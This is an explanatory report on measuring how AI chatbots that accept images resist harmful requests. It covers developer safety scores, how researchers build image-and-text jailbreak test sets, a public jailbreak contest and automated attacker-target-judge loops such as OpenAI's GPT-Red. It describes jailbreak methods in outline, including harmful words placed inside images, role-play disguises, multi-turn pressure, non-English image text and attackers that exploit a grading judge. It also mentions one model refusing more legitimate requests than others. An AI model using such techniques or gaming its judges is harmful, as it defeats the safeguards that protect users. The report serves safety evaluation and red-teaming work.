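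This is an adaptive test of a system with its safeguards in place, which is more demanding than giving a fixed list of prompts to a model alone. But it covers only one subject, and the description does not mention images. A company that can run such an attacker on text has most of what it needs for an image version, though the attacker would also need a way to make or choose pictures.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which Anthropic published when it released the models in November 2026, lists vision among the improvements. Better vision can help a model recognise a dangerous scene and refuse, but it also removes some of the accidental protection that comes from misreading a picture. An image safety score for an older model may therefore not apply to its successor, even if the safety training is unchanged.

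### Why computer-use and prompt-injection scores don't fill the gap

A model that operates a computer for its user usually receives many images as screenshots. The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards each have a section on malicious computer use and another on prompt injection, either of which could easily be mistaken for a test of image safety.

A test of malicious computer use checks whether the model will carry out a harmful task. For example, a tester might type an instruction to set up a hundred fake accounts, and the model would then use screenshots to see where to click. The screenshots don't usually contain the forbidden request or show a forbidden object, so a refusal shows mainly that the model understood the typed instruction.

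In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, so a model can get better at refusing dishonest users while becoming easier for outsiders to hijack. Anthropic found, for example, that Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 at refusing malicious requests but somewhat less robust in several settings where it acts as an agent, including against prompt injection. The company says its safeguards closed the gap in practice.

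Scores for agents and for ordinary chat can also differ. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5's results on harmful requests as broadly comparable to Opus 5's. But when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent for coding and computer use, without the additional production safeguards, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model evaluated. Neither result can replace a test in which a user uploads a photograph and asks for forbidden advice.

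### Why the scores of two developers cannot be ranked

Claude 3 Opus responded harmlessly to 97.9% of image prompts in 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.979 on hate with images in 2026. These figures can't be used to judge which model is safer, because Anthropic's covers conversations on many subjects, while OpenAI's covers only hate and comes from a test set that OpenAI has not published.

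The mix of prompts alone can produce a large difference in scores. A model that gives harmful help in response to 1% of open requests and 10% of disguised ones would score 98.1% on a test in which 90% of the requests are open, but 94.5% on a test with equal numbers of each. Anthropic's overall rate for Opus 5 combines 16 policy areas and seven languages, while OpenAI reports its image results in six categories, so an average across OpenAI's categories would still reflect a different mix of prompts from Anthropic's.

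The two companies also apply different rules: Anthropic's test passes an answer that doesn't facilitate the requested harm, while OpenAI's passes one that breaks none of OpenAI's safety policies. A frank answer about drug doses may count as harm reduction or as forbidden help, depending on the policy and on how the grader reads it.

The system around the model also affects the results. Opus 5's share of harmful answers was 2.2 percentage points lower on claude.ai than on the API, while all five Claude models compared on the API were within 1.2 points of each other. A reader who compared one company's bare model with another's product could easily credit better training for a difference caused by a system prompt.

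Some of these tests reveal little about a product's safeguards, including a test of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company releases its most capable model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The previous versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had harmless response rates of 96.94% and 97.09% on the API, a difference within the margins of error. The similar rates are unsurprising because the test left out the production safeguards.

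Tests from the same developer can rank the same models differently. Opus 5 had the lowest harmless response rate of the five Claude models on the API. In the same card, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested in an automated audit. Both results may be correct, since the two tests put the models in different situations. Anthropic also warns that its scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it routinely updates the tests. It adds that conversation scores for different subjects are not comparable because each subject has its own grading rubric.

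A fair ranking would need the same images and wording for every model, comparable configurations and a single grading standard. Outside researchers have come closer to this than the developers have. Röttger et al. and Wang et al. each sent one set of prompts to models from several companies and graded all the answers the same way.

### The tests of OpenAI and Anthropic side by side

The table includes Anthropic's 2026 test to show what the company now reports about harmful requests, although Anthropic's description of the test does not mention images. "Not stated" means the developer's description of that test omits the detail.

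| | OpenAI: GPT-4V screenshots, 2023 | OpenAI: image-input evaluation, 2025–2026 | Anthropic: Claude 3 red teaming, 2024 | Anthropic: Opus 5 harmful requests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image misuse test? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No images mentioned |
| Image jailbreak test? | Yes, known text jailbreaks turned into images | No disguise mentioned | Not described as one, though testers could press over several turns | No images mentioned |
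| Who or what wrote the prompts? | OpenAI converted existing text prompts | Not stated | Anthropic's Trust & Safety team | Single messages: not stated. Conversations: experts wrote the scenario and Claude Opus 4.6 the messages |
| Fixed or adaptive? | Fixed | Apparently fixed | Unclear; later turns may have adapted | Single messages fixed; conversations apparently adaptive |
| Bare model or product? | Model with a "refusal system" | Not stated for images; the text tests of GPT-6 Astra used the bare model | Not stated | Model with and without the claude.ai system prompt, no production monitoring |
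| Set size | Not stated | Not stated; the scores imply at least 667 answers in the largest category | 378 prompts | Not stated; the margins imply about 28,000 single-message answers on claude.ai |
| Intervals | None | None in the 2025 and May 2026 tables | None in the text, but the counts allow a calculation | Yes |
| Examples | One jailbreak screenshot | None | Several, including one on fraud | Descriptions of some failures |

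## Building a fixed set of image-and-text test prompts

Developers publish few of their image prompts, so the best guidance on building a test set comes from outside researchers, who describe their methods and often release their prompts. Most choose harm categories, write requests, decide what each image will contribute, review the items and try them on some models. Careful builders also write a text control, which is the same harmful request in plain text. Each step can introduce errors that later look like differences in safety.

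### Choosing the harm categories

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first large public sets. Its 13 categories come from the usage policies of OpenAI and of Meta's Llama 2. Eight cover requests for plainly harmful help: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, pornography and privacy violations. The other five are political lobbying, government decisions, legal opinions, financial advice and health consultations. There, a model can fail by expressing a political opinion or by giving professional advice without a disclaimer.

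The choice of categories strongly affects the result. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, gave unsafe answers to between 79% and 95% of plain-text questions in the five political and professional categories, but to between 3% and 26% in the eight plainly harmful ones. Averaged over all 13 categories, its attack success rate rose from 41% with plain text to 72% when the key words appeared in an image. Averaged over only the eight plainly harmful categories, it rose from 11% to 55%. Including the political and professional categories therefore makes the model look less safe overall and the image look less important.

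*Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) reuses questions from MM-SafetyBench in a new set of 400 image-question pairs and keeps only those eight categories.

The number of questions per category matters too. MM-SafetyBench has 44 questions on malware and 167 on financial advice, but its overall average weights every category equally, so one malware question counts almost four times as much as one on financial advice.

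Röttger and colleagues divided MSTS into 40 narrow categories with ten prompts in each. This spreads the test over many subjects, but a single unsafe answer changes a category's score by ten percentage points. They left out child sexual exploitation because such images would create particular legal and ethical risks, so a good MSTS score is no evidence that a model handles that subject safely.

### Writing the requests

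Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the questions for MM-SafetyBench. They removed near-duplicates, then had GPT-4 answer the remaining questions and discarded any that it answered precisely. The discarded questions were probably harmless, but this filter favors GPT-4 because it kept only questions that GPT-4 had avoided answering precisely. None of the 12 models in the paper's main comparison had this advantage, since GPT-4 was not among them, but a later comparison that included GPT-4 would be unfair to the other models.

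Röttger and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand, with an adult user of a general-purpose assistant in mind. Each test case has a short phrase and a photograph, such as "take this on a plane" with a picture of a gun. They put every phrase into two templates, "Should I ...?" and "I am going to ...". The fixed wording makes it easier to compare subjects, but it limits the test to two kinds of message, neither of which is a direct request for instructions.

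Liu and colleagues observed that commands drew more unsafe answers than polite requests, with and without images. If one category of prompts contains more commands than another, it may look more dangerous just because of the phrasing.

The 26 red-teamers in the study by Ford and colleagues wrote prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, and chose from several kinds of disguise. Of the 726 prompts, 254 used role play, 124 presented the request as serving a good purpose, and 108 told the model not to refuse. Letting writers choose produces more varied attacks than a template does. But if writers prefer certain disguises for certain subjects, a tester can't easily tell whether the subject or the disguise caused a failure.

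### Deciding what the image carries

For MM-SafetyBench, GPT-4 picked out the key phrase in each question, usually the part that made it harmful. Liu and colleagues replaced the phrase with a reference to the image and made three images for each question:

- a picture of the phrase, generated with Stable Diffusion
- the phrase itself in black letters on a white background
- the picture with the written phrase underneath

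The 1,680 questions therefore became 5,040 image-question pairs. Across the eight plainly harmful categories, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate was 11% with plain text, 16% with the generated picture alone, 55% with the writing alone and 56% with both, so most of the increase came from moving words into the image.

The malware questions show how an unclear picture can distort a score. The attack success rate was 26% with plain text, 20% with a generated picture and 66% with a picture of writing. Malware has no obvious appearance, so the model probably could not tell what many of the generated pictures stood for, and some of its safe answers were probably misunderstandings.

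Photographs avoid some of these problems. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* takes its images from the web and converts some of them into pencil sketches and pixel art. Comparing the styles shows whether a model's refusals depend on realistic pictures, but the conversion can remove the small detail that makes a scene harmful.

Builders can make the opposite mistake and leave the harm in the typed text. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, call this visual safety information leakage. They check for it with a safety classifier J, which labels a text T and an image I as safe or unsafe. An unsafe pair leaks if

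J(T, I) = J(T),

meaning that the classifier also labels the text unsafe without the image.

Hu and colleagues applied the check to four public sets. Between 97% and 99.7% of the pairs that the classifier labelled unsafe were also unsafe as text alone. A model can therefore do well on such sets without understanding the images. After training on text examples only, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe answers to 96.4% of SafeBench and 99.6% of VLSafe, two of these sets.

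The check depends on the accuracy of its classifier. On one of the four sets, the classifier labelled 31% of the pairs unsafe, so the result does not cover the other 69%. A classifier that gives too little weight to images would also exaggerate the leakage. This is a realistic concern because *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) found that when models judged the safety of an image and text together, their verdicts followed the text more closely than the image.

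To build a set without leaks, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful questions in neutral language. GPT-4o then filtered out questions that were still harmful by themselves and questions that had lost their original meaning. The second filter is important because neutral wording can make a request so vague that a harmless answer satisfies it. The finished set, VLSBench, has 2,241 pairs.

### Harm that arises only from the combination

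Palaskar and colleagues at Apple rated the image, the text and the two together separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content concerns a harmful subject without malicious intent, as in a history lesson. There are 27 possible combinations of ratings, of which 17 occurred in their set.

Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed image subjects for 15 harm categories, which were used to search a large collection for real photographs. A model then wrote a text for each photograph, with instructions on how harmful the text should be, both alone and combined with the photograph. Human annotators assigned the final ratings. The finished set has 8,187 image-text pairs, including 2,689 that are unsafe in combination.

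Few of these pairs combine an image and a text that are each safe alone but unsafe together. The paper reports annotator agreement for this group from 126 pairwise comparisons. Three annotators produce three comparisons per item, so the group probably contains only about 40 items. Such pairs seem hard to generate in bulk, which may be a reason to write them by hand, as Röttger and colleagues did.

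In the main VLSU test, models classify prompts as safe, borderline or unsafe. Accuracy was around 90% when the image, the text and their combination were all unsafe, but 20% to 55%, depending on the model, when only the combination was unsafe. The lower figures are each based on about 40 items, so their margins of error are roughly 15 percentage points, but the gap is too large to be chance.

A model that misclassifies a prompt may still give a harmless answer. Palaskar and colleagues compared 17 models as classifiers but measured refusals for only two, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and did not compare them with refusals of equivalent text-only requests. VLSU therefore can't show whether images made harmful answers more or less likely.

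### Writing a text control for each item

A text-only control is easy to write when the image contains only words, because the tester can type the same words, as OpenAI could have done with its 2023 screenshots. Photographs are harder because the tester must decide how to describe them. If the prompt is "Should I take this on a plane?" with a picture of a gun, the control might name a gun. But the gun in the photograph may be small or look like a toy, so a model might refuse the text only because the text is easier to understand.

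Röttger and colleagues wrote a text-only control for each of their 400 image prompts and tested both versions on two models. MiniCPM-2.6, an open model, gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the image prompts and 2.5% of the text prompts. GPT-4o's rate was 1.0% for both. The images made only MiniCPM-2.6 less safe, although both models misunderstood the image prompts more often than the text prompts.

Long, disguised requests are harder to match across image and text versions. Ford and colleagues required both versions to use the same kind of disguise, but one example pair in the writers' instructions also changes the task. The image version asks the model to describe a scene in which a monitor displays a false medical claim, while the text version asks it to argue for the claim. If a model answers one and refuses the other, the difference in task may be the cause.

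*Scenes as an Attack Surface* keeps the original harmful question beside each image version, and this question can serve as the control. But the image version differs from it in wording as well as in having an image. A better control would keep the new wording and replace only the reference to the image with a short description, because the harmful content is in the picture and would be lost if the picture were simply removed. A third version could pair that description with a blank image, as Zhang and colleagues did.

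### Having the items reviewed

Reviewers need to check that the image is clear, that it matches the text and that the request has kept its meaning. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* describes a manual review that removed items failing any of these checks. Reviewers who read the text before seeing the image can also check whether the text leaks what the image is meant to convey.

Palaskar and colleagues had a pool of 225 experienced annotators. Usually three of them rated each item's text and its image-text combination, while one of the paper's authors rated the image. Pairs of annotators agreed 94% of the time when image, text and combination were all safe, but only 54% of the time when a borderline image and a borderline text were unsafe together.

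Removing every disputed item would raise agreement but also remove many of the hardest cases. A builder could instead publish the ratings and report scores with and without those items.

Translations need their own review. Native speakers translated MSTS into ten languages with the pictures in view. When Röttger and colleagues tested MiniCPM-2.6 on the translations, 36.5% of its Hindi answers were unsafe. In Arabic, only 3% were unsafe, but 82% were "safe by accident", so the low unsafe rate is weak evidence of safety.

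### Testing a pilot model

A pilot run can reveal images that a model can't read. Before sending the harmful request, the tester can show the model each image and ask it to copy any text or name the main object. The tester can report failures on this check separately for each model, because another model may be able to read the same image.

Liu and colleagues found several models that seemed safe because they misread the text, described the picture or otherwise failed to understand the question. They therefore reported a refusal rate alongside the attack success rate. IDEFICS, an open model, had a low attack success rate mainly because it gave irrelevant answers. LLaVA-1.5 understood more and rarely refused.

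Stronger models can have the same problem to a smaller degree. In MSTS, 5.5% of GPT-4o's answers to image prompts were safe by accident, compared with 0.5% of its answers to the text versions.

A pilot also shows whether the test is too easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no unsafe answers to the 400 MSTS prompts, so its true failure rate on similar prompts was probably below 0.75%. The same prompts could hardly measure any improvement in a newer model. Removing every item the pilot model refuses would make the set harder, but would also make that model look worse than its competitors.

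The instructions given to the model also need to stay fixed. On a 168-question version of MM-SafetyBench, a short instruction to refuse harmful requests cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 77% to 16%. Palaskar and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 refused 91% of unsafe prompts and 62% of borderline ones when its instructions emphasised harmlessness, but only 54% and 10% when they emphasised helpfulness.

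### Why studies disagree about images and text

Ford and colleagues sent their 726 prompts to four models in May and June 2025 and collected 2,904 answers, which 17 annotators rated on a five-point scale of harm. In a 2026 follow-up, the team sent the same prompts to four newer models from the same companies, and 12 annotators rated another 2,904 answers.

Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, tested plainly worded harmful requests in seven languages. They drew three samples of 140 prompts from a public collection, machine-translated them, and checked only some of the translations. They sent each prompt either as typed text or as black text on a white image, with no other message. GPT-4o judged the answers from three models. The table omits the versions with a jailbreak in the system prompt.

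| Study | Model | Harmful answers with text only | Harmful answers with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, eight harmful categories | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11% | 16% (picture), 55% (writing) |
| Röttger and colleagues | MiniCPM-2.6 | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| | GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Ford and colleagues | GPT-4o | 30% | 8% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 7% |
| | Pixtral 12B | 64% | 61% |
| | Qwen VL Plus | 32% | 45% |
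| Follow-up with the same 726 prompts | GPT-5 | 26% | 27% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 19% |
| | Pixtral Large | 60% | 50% |
| | Qwen Omni | 33% | 35% |
| Derner and Batistič, English | GPT-4.1 mini | 1% | 5% |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 11% | 4% |
| | Qwen2-VL-72B | 2% | 3% |
| Derner and Batistič, Slovenian | GPT-4.1 mini | 2% | 21% |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 5% | 22% |
| | Qwen2-VL-72B | 9% | 29% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the test sets used images. MM-SafetyBench always put the key phrase in the image. Of the 363 image prompts in the 726-prompt set, 211 combined harmful text with a harmless picture, 89 put the harmful text inside the image, and only 63 combined a harmful picture with harmless text. Most of the image prompts still contained harmful text, so the picture could do little to hide the request. It may even have made some models more cautious, as the blank canvas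 did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. That could help explain why GPT-4o gave far fewer harmful answers when an image was present.

Language matters too, because an English-only test would have missed most of the weakness that Derner and Batistič found to requests written inside images. In English, putting the request in an image raised the rate for two of the three models they tested and lowered it for the third. MMJailBench likewise found no consistent effect from moving English instructions into an image. In Slovenian, the rate rose by 17 to 20 percentage points for all three of the models Derner and Batistič tested. GPT-4.1 mini usually refused harmful requests typed in Slovenian, so it could recognise them in that language, but it refused them much less often as images. In Valencian, its rate rose from 1% to 32%.

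The age of the models may also play a part. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and Liu and colleagues suggest that developers usually trained such models' connection between images and text without safety examples. In the follow-up to the 726-prompt study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same rates with and without images. The newer models weren't necessarily safer than their predecessors, since GPT-5's rate with images was 27%, compared with 8% for GPT-4o.

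The increase occurred even though the test should have favoured the newer models, since the red-teamers could revise their prompts after refusals by the older models but not after refusals by the newer ones. However, 17 people rated the first set of answers and 12 rated the second, so stricter annotators could account for part of the change. The team tried to adjust for differences between annotators but reports that its statistical model did not fully converge.

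Text did slightly better than images in the original study, and a different definition of harm cannot explain this. The published success rates match the share of ratings above "not at all harmful", so they include answers that annotators considered only mildly harmful. Counting only "very harmful" and "extremely harmful" ratings lowers the overall rates to 19% for text and 16% for images, with text still ahead.

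### What a public competition can find

Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests for breaking AI models, held its Visual Vulnerabilities challenge from 19 March to 20 April 2025. Participants competed for $60,000 in prizes by using adaptive attacks to get harmful answers from six image-capable models.

Croft's *Picture Perfect Jailbreaks* reports 14,448 confirmed jailbreaks from 41,233 submissions and 193,309 conversational turns, a success rate of 35% per submission or 7.5% per turn. Gray Swan released new goals every week, such as getting a model to identify the exact address of a building in a photograph. People and AI models judged each submission on harmfulness, originality and how much it relied on the image.

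The winner used one role-play template for every goal, changing the text slightly and using a new image each time. A fixed set might include the same idea only once among hundreds of prompts, which wouldn't show how widely it works. The winner also found that many models became easier to jailbreak over several turns. Most of the fixed sets described here can't test for this because they use single messages.

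The contest also exposed unclear rules. Judges had trouble deciding whether a wrong answer about an optical illusion was a safety failure or an ordinary mistake. They also debated whether a faint watermark in an image counted as part of the user's message. A builder can write rules for such cases before the test.

Competition results are less useful for ranking models, because participants may not have put the same effort into each model and had good reason to reuse attacks that had already worked. The success rate ranged from about 5.2% per turn for the most resistant model to 9.4% for the least. Croft says about half the models refused one kind of request when it came without its picture, but reports no controlled comparison, so the results don't show how much the images helped.

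A builder can turn successful contest attacks into a fixed set by removing near-copies, writing text-only controls and sending the same prompts to every model. A fair comparison would need new prompts, or models other than the six that participants attacked.

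## Running automated attacks against a chatbot that accepts images

In an automated attack, a program reads the chatbot's refusal, changes the picture or the wording, and tries again, whereas a fixed prompt stays the same however the chatbot responds. Contestants in Gray Swan's challenge did much the same by hand. The most detailed published account of this method comes from OpenAI and deals mostly with text and prompt injection. Evaluators can also use it to test for image jailbreaks, but pictures make the attack slower to run and its results harder to score.

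### The attack loop

An automated attack usually runs as a loop of three models. The attacker receives a harmful goal, such as getting a chatbot to explain how to enter a cinema without a ticket, and produces an input. The target, the chatbot being tested, answers. A judge scores the answer against the goal. The attacker then uses the answer and the score to revise its input, and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

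Suppose the attacker sends a drawing of a cinema entrance with a plain typed question. The target refuses, and the judge scores the response 1 out of 5. The attacker then changes the picture, and the target replies with general remarks about how cinemas check tickets. The judge still counts this as a failure but scores it 2, which indicates to the attacker that the change helped. A yes-or-no verdict would have been the same for both attempts and wouldn't have shown the improvement.

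*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's automated attacker of the same name. GPT-Red has two tools, a terminal for writing an attack into a file and another for sending the file to the target. It gets back the target's response, feedback from judge models and often the probabilities that the target assigned to its own words. It can then edit the file or write a short program that produces many variants. When it judges an attack good enough or runs out of time, it submits one final attack. In training, OpenAI discarded the trial runs and rewarded GPT-Red only if the submitted attack worked in a fresh run against the target.

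An automated attacker succeeds more often when it can see how the target answered its earlier attempts. Wallace and colleagues had a language model try to make a target break an instruction from its developer, either in independent attempts or in sequence with the earlier results visible. With the same number of calls to the target, the sequential attacker succeeded on more tasks, and its advantage grew with the number of calls.

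OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, rewarding the attacker for valid attacks and the target models for resisting them and finishing their original task. In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of tricks. Training against many targets at once pushed it to look for each one's particular weakness. An evaluator who tunes an attacker on only one chatbot should expect a similarly narrow range of attacks.

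### Settings that change the result

The same chatbot can look safe or unsafe depending on how the tester sets up the automated attack. *A Standardized Evaluation Framework for Automated Red Teaming and Robust Refusal* introduced HarmBench, an early attempt to standardize such tests, and used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. For an image-capable chatbot, an evaluator needs to fix and report which attacker is used, its access to the target, the harmful goals it pursues, the number of attempts and turns it is allowed, and the rule for when it stops.

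Access covers everything the attacker can see or use. An ordinary user sees only the chatbot's answer. When OpenAI attacked Astra with its safeguards in place, many internal testers could also read the model's private reasoning and the company's safeguard policies, which OpenAI says made jailbreaks easier to find. Four outside firms used a testing interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. A jailbreak that one of these groups found in an hour might take an ordinary user far longer.

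When outsiders run automated attacks through an ordinary account, the target may change during the test. OpenAI refuses requests more readily from accounts it assesses as higher risk, and it can suspend or ban accounts that show a pattern of escalation towards harm. An automated attacker produces that pattern, so a drop in its success rate partway through may come from a change in the account's status. Evaluators can avoid this by arranging research access with the developer beforehand.

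Testers measure an attack's budget in different units. Wallace and colleagues count calls to the target in one experiment and the attacker's tokens in another. OpenAI estimates that Astra's answers in one portion of the automated attacks took 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, or about 23 years on a single chip. The estimate excludes the computing used by the attackers. The number of attempts per harm goal is probably the most useful unit for comparing chatbots, with the total cost reported alongside it.

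An attempt can be a single message or a whole conversation, so the evaluator also has to state the maximum number of turns and whether the target remembers earlier attempts. In September 2026, OpenAI tested dots, its always-on agents powered by Astra, without this memory. An internal version of GPT-Red refined one malicious email at a time, and each version went to a new copy of the agent that had not seen the earlier ones. OpenAI recorded no successes in 2,638 valid attempts across 100 such chains, or about 26 attempts per chain. An agent that remembered the earlier emails might have been more likely to reject later ones, or it might have complied after repeated pressure.

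The choice of attacker can greatly change the result. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues reused the scenarios of a 2025 prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote attacks without access to the target, and much better when it had access. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post on the same work, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. A tester who had used only the human attacks would therefore have judged GPT-5.1 far more resistant. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

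Independent testers cannot repeat these experiments with GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it for internal use. They also need an attacker that will write attacks, which a commercial chatbot may refuse to do. In the experiment with sequential attempts, Wallace and colleagues used an internal "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse.

The stopping rule determines what happens after an attack succeeds. Ending the search immediately saves money, but a chatbot's answers vary, so an attack that worked once may not work again. OpenAI guards against this by rerunning the submitted attack. An evaluator could also repeat each successful attack several times and publish how often it worked, separately from the share of goals for which the attacker found at least one successful attack.

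Finally, the evaluator has to choose the harm goals and exclude successful attacks that give the user nothing new. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes people as good at identifying diverse problems and automated methods as a way to generate examples and attacks at larger scale, which suggests that people should write or at least review the goals. For its jailbreak training, OpenAI rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden content and asked only for a translation or similar change, since the answer would tell the user nothing materially new. It also rejected attacks that did not resemble plausible conversations. Excluding attacks that already contain the forbidden content is even more important in image tests. If an attacker uploads a page of forbidden instructions and asks the chatbot to transcribe it, the judge may rate the answer as harmful even though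 the user already had the page.

Without such rules, the attacker may learn to exploit the judge. In one of OpenAI's text exercises, the target had an instruction never to output symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this.

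### The static jailbreak set for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used automated attackers in two tests of Astra. The first used the static set of attacks that GPT-Red and other attacker models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The table shows the share of these attacks in which each model refused to give unsafe help, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI added to the card later in September.

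| Model | Biology, high risk | Biology, severe | Violence, moderate | Violence, severe | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 11.5% (8.3–14.9) | 12.1% (8.8–15.5) | 22.3% (18.1–26.5) | 38.0% (33.1–43.0) | 57.0% (51.9–62.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) |
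| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% (81.8–88.9) | 81.3% (77.0–84.9) | 89.5% (86.0–92.2) | 90.5% (87.1–93.1) | 79.8% (75.4–83.5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% (69.1–77.9) | 73.0% (68.3–77.2) | 77.0% (72.5–81.0) | 89.3% (85.7–92.0) | 87.5% (83.8–90.5) |

The interval widths imply roughly 350 to 400 answers in each area. That is enough to show that Astra resists these prompts much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the size of the gap is misleading.

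Two equally robust models might each comply with 10% of a large pool of disguised requests, with unrelated failures. If a tester keeps only the prompts that worked on the first model, that model will fail on almost all of them, while the second will fail on about 10%. The second model then seems far safer, but the whole difference comes from how the prompts were selected. If the models share weaknesses, the gap narrows but does not disappear.

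OpenAI doesn't state whether it kept only successful prompts, but telling attackers to defeat past models has a similar effect. Another test in the card suggests how large that effect may be. On OpenAI's biology refusal evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe answers to 94.3% of severe requests and Astra to 99.8%, a gap of 5.5 points. On the static jailbreaks for severe biological risk, the gap is 88 points. Jailbreaks are harder than ordinary requests, so some of the larger gap probably reflects a real improvement in Astra. Readers can't separate that improvement from the effect of selection using the published numbers.

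Comparing the three GPT-6 models is fairer, provided that none of them was a target when the attackers wrote the prompts. Astra refused more often than GPT-6 Sol in every area. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the three, scored higher than GPT-6 Sol on cybersecurity, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

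OpenAI reports one combined score per area. Half of the prompts came from the held-out attacker, and a separate score for that half would show how well Astra's resistance carries over to an unfamiliar attacker. Astra failed on 8.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, so it must have refused at least 83% of the held-out half, even if every failure occurred there. The corresponding minimum for high-risk biology is 94.6%. Those are good results for prompts from a new attacker, though this attacker, too, had written them with older models in mind.

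Test results can depend heavily on what is held out of training. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a group of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and the subject of agentic coding. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks. OpenAI says the same model failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The two kinds of attack differ, but a reader who saw only the second figure would think GPT-5.6 had little room to improve.

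### The multi-turn test and the missing safeguards

In OpenAI's second test, the attackers converse with each model and change their strategy based on its answers, so the older models are not at the disadvantage they have with the static set. OpenAI derived these attackers from its internal red-teaming exercises. It kept them out of training and describes them as quite different from the attackers used for training.

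OpenAI scores the answers by whether they could meaningfully help someone carry out the harmful request. It reports worst-case success over n attempts, so a model that refuses nine times and helps on the tenth fails when n is ten. The score can only fall or stay level as n grows, and a faster fall means that persistence helps an attacker more.

OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models and considers this promising evidence that the model's robustness extends to new attackers. It presents the results in a chart but does not state the scores in the text. Its description also omits the number of harm goals and the maximum number of turns, which another laboratory would need to repeat the test on its own model and compare the curves.

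Both tests target the bare model, so they do not measure how often a ChatGPT user could obtain forbidden help. OpenAI ran separate automated attacks on Astra and its safeguards together, covering biology and cybersecurity. Its testers looked especially for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one.

OpenAI reports mixed results for these attacks. Neither earlier cybersecurity jailbreaks nor systematic variations on known ones succeeded on its benchmark for writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Searches for new techniques did find jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI does not give a success rate for these searches, and a rate would be hard to interpret because the testers could see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies.

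OpenAI does not mention images in its descriptions of the static and multi-turn tests, so its card does not show how well Astra resists an attacker that can revise a picture.

### What pictures add to the loop

An attacker that works only with text can change the words and their order. With an image, it can also change the objects, style, layout and any writing in the picture, as well as how the picture relates to the typed message. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains more than three million colour values. Most random changes to those values do nothing useful, so the attacker must either choose its changes to the picture well or make a great many attempts.

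Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *PHANTOM*, a dataset of attacks on image-capable models, why automated attacks on these models take a lot of computation. A search may have to change both the image and the text while keeping them consistent with each other. For example, if the picture changes from a ticket office to a turnstile, a message that refers to "the window" no longer makes sense. Each step may also require calculations through both the vision encoder and the language model.

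Image attacks add the work of making the picture. GPT-Red can revise a text attack by editing a few words in a file. For image attacks, Wallace and colleagues connected it to OpenAI's image generator and required it to submit only a rendered image. It could revise the layout, source material and writing before submitting. Black letters on a white background are easy to draw, but a realistic photograph or document needs a new call to the generator for every version. Commercial image generators may also refuse to draw some harmful subjects, which would leave those subjects out of the test.

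Images also raise the cost of running the target. At the rate in OpenAI's developer guide, Astra uses 1,229 tokens for a picture of that size. A test with 100 harm goals and 50 attempts at each would use about 6.1 million tokens on the pictures alone. An evaluator with a fixed budget might therefore give the image attacker fewer attempts than the text attacker and wrongly conclude that images are harmless. As in the previous chapter, the test needs a text-only control, here with the same attacker, goals and number of attempts.

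The judge must see the image as well as the typed message and the goal. Without the image, it can't tell whether a "yes" is dangerous, as in the bleach example, or whether the target has misread the picture. An error like this affects one score in a fixed test, but in a loop it also misleads the attacker, which may use the rest of its budget refining a picture that the target misread. Asking the target in a new conversation what the picture shows, as in a pilot run, can prevent this.

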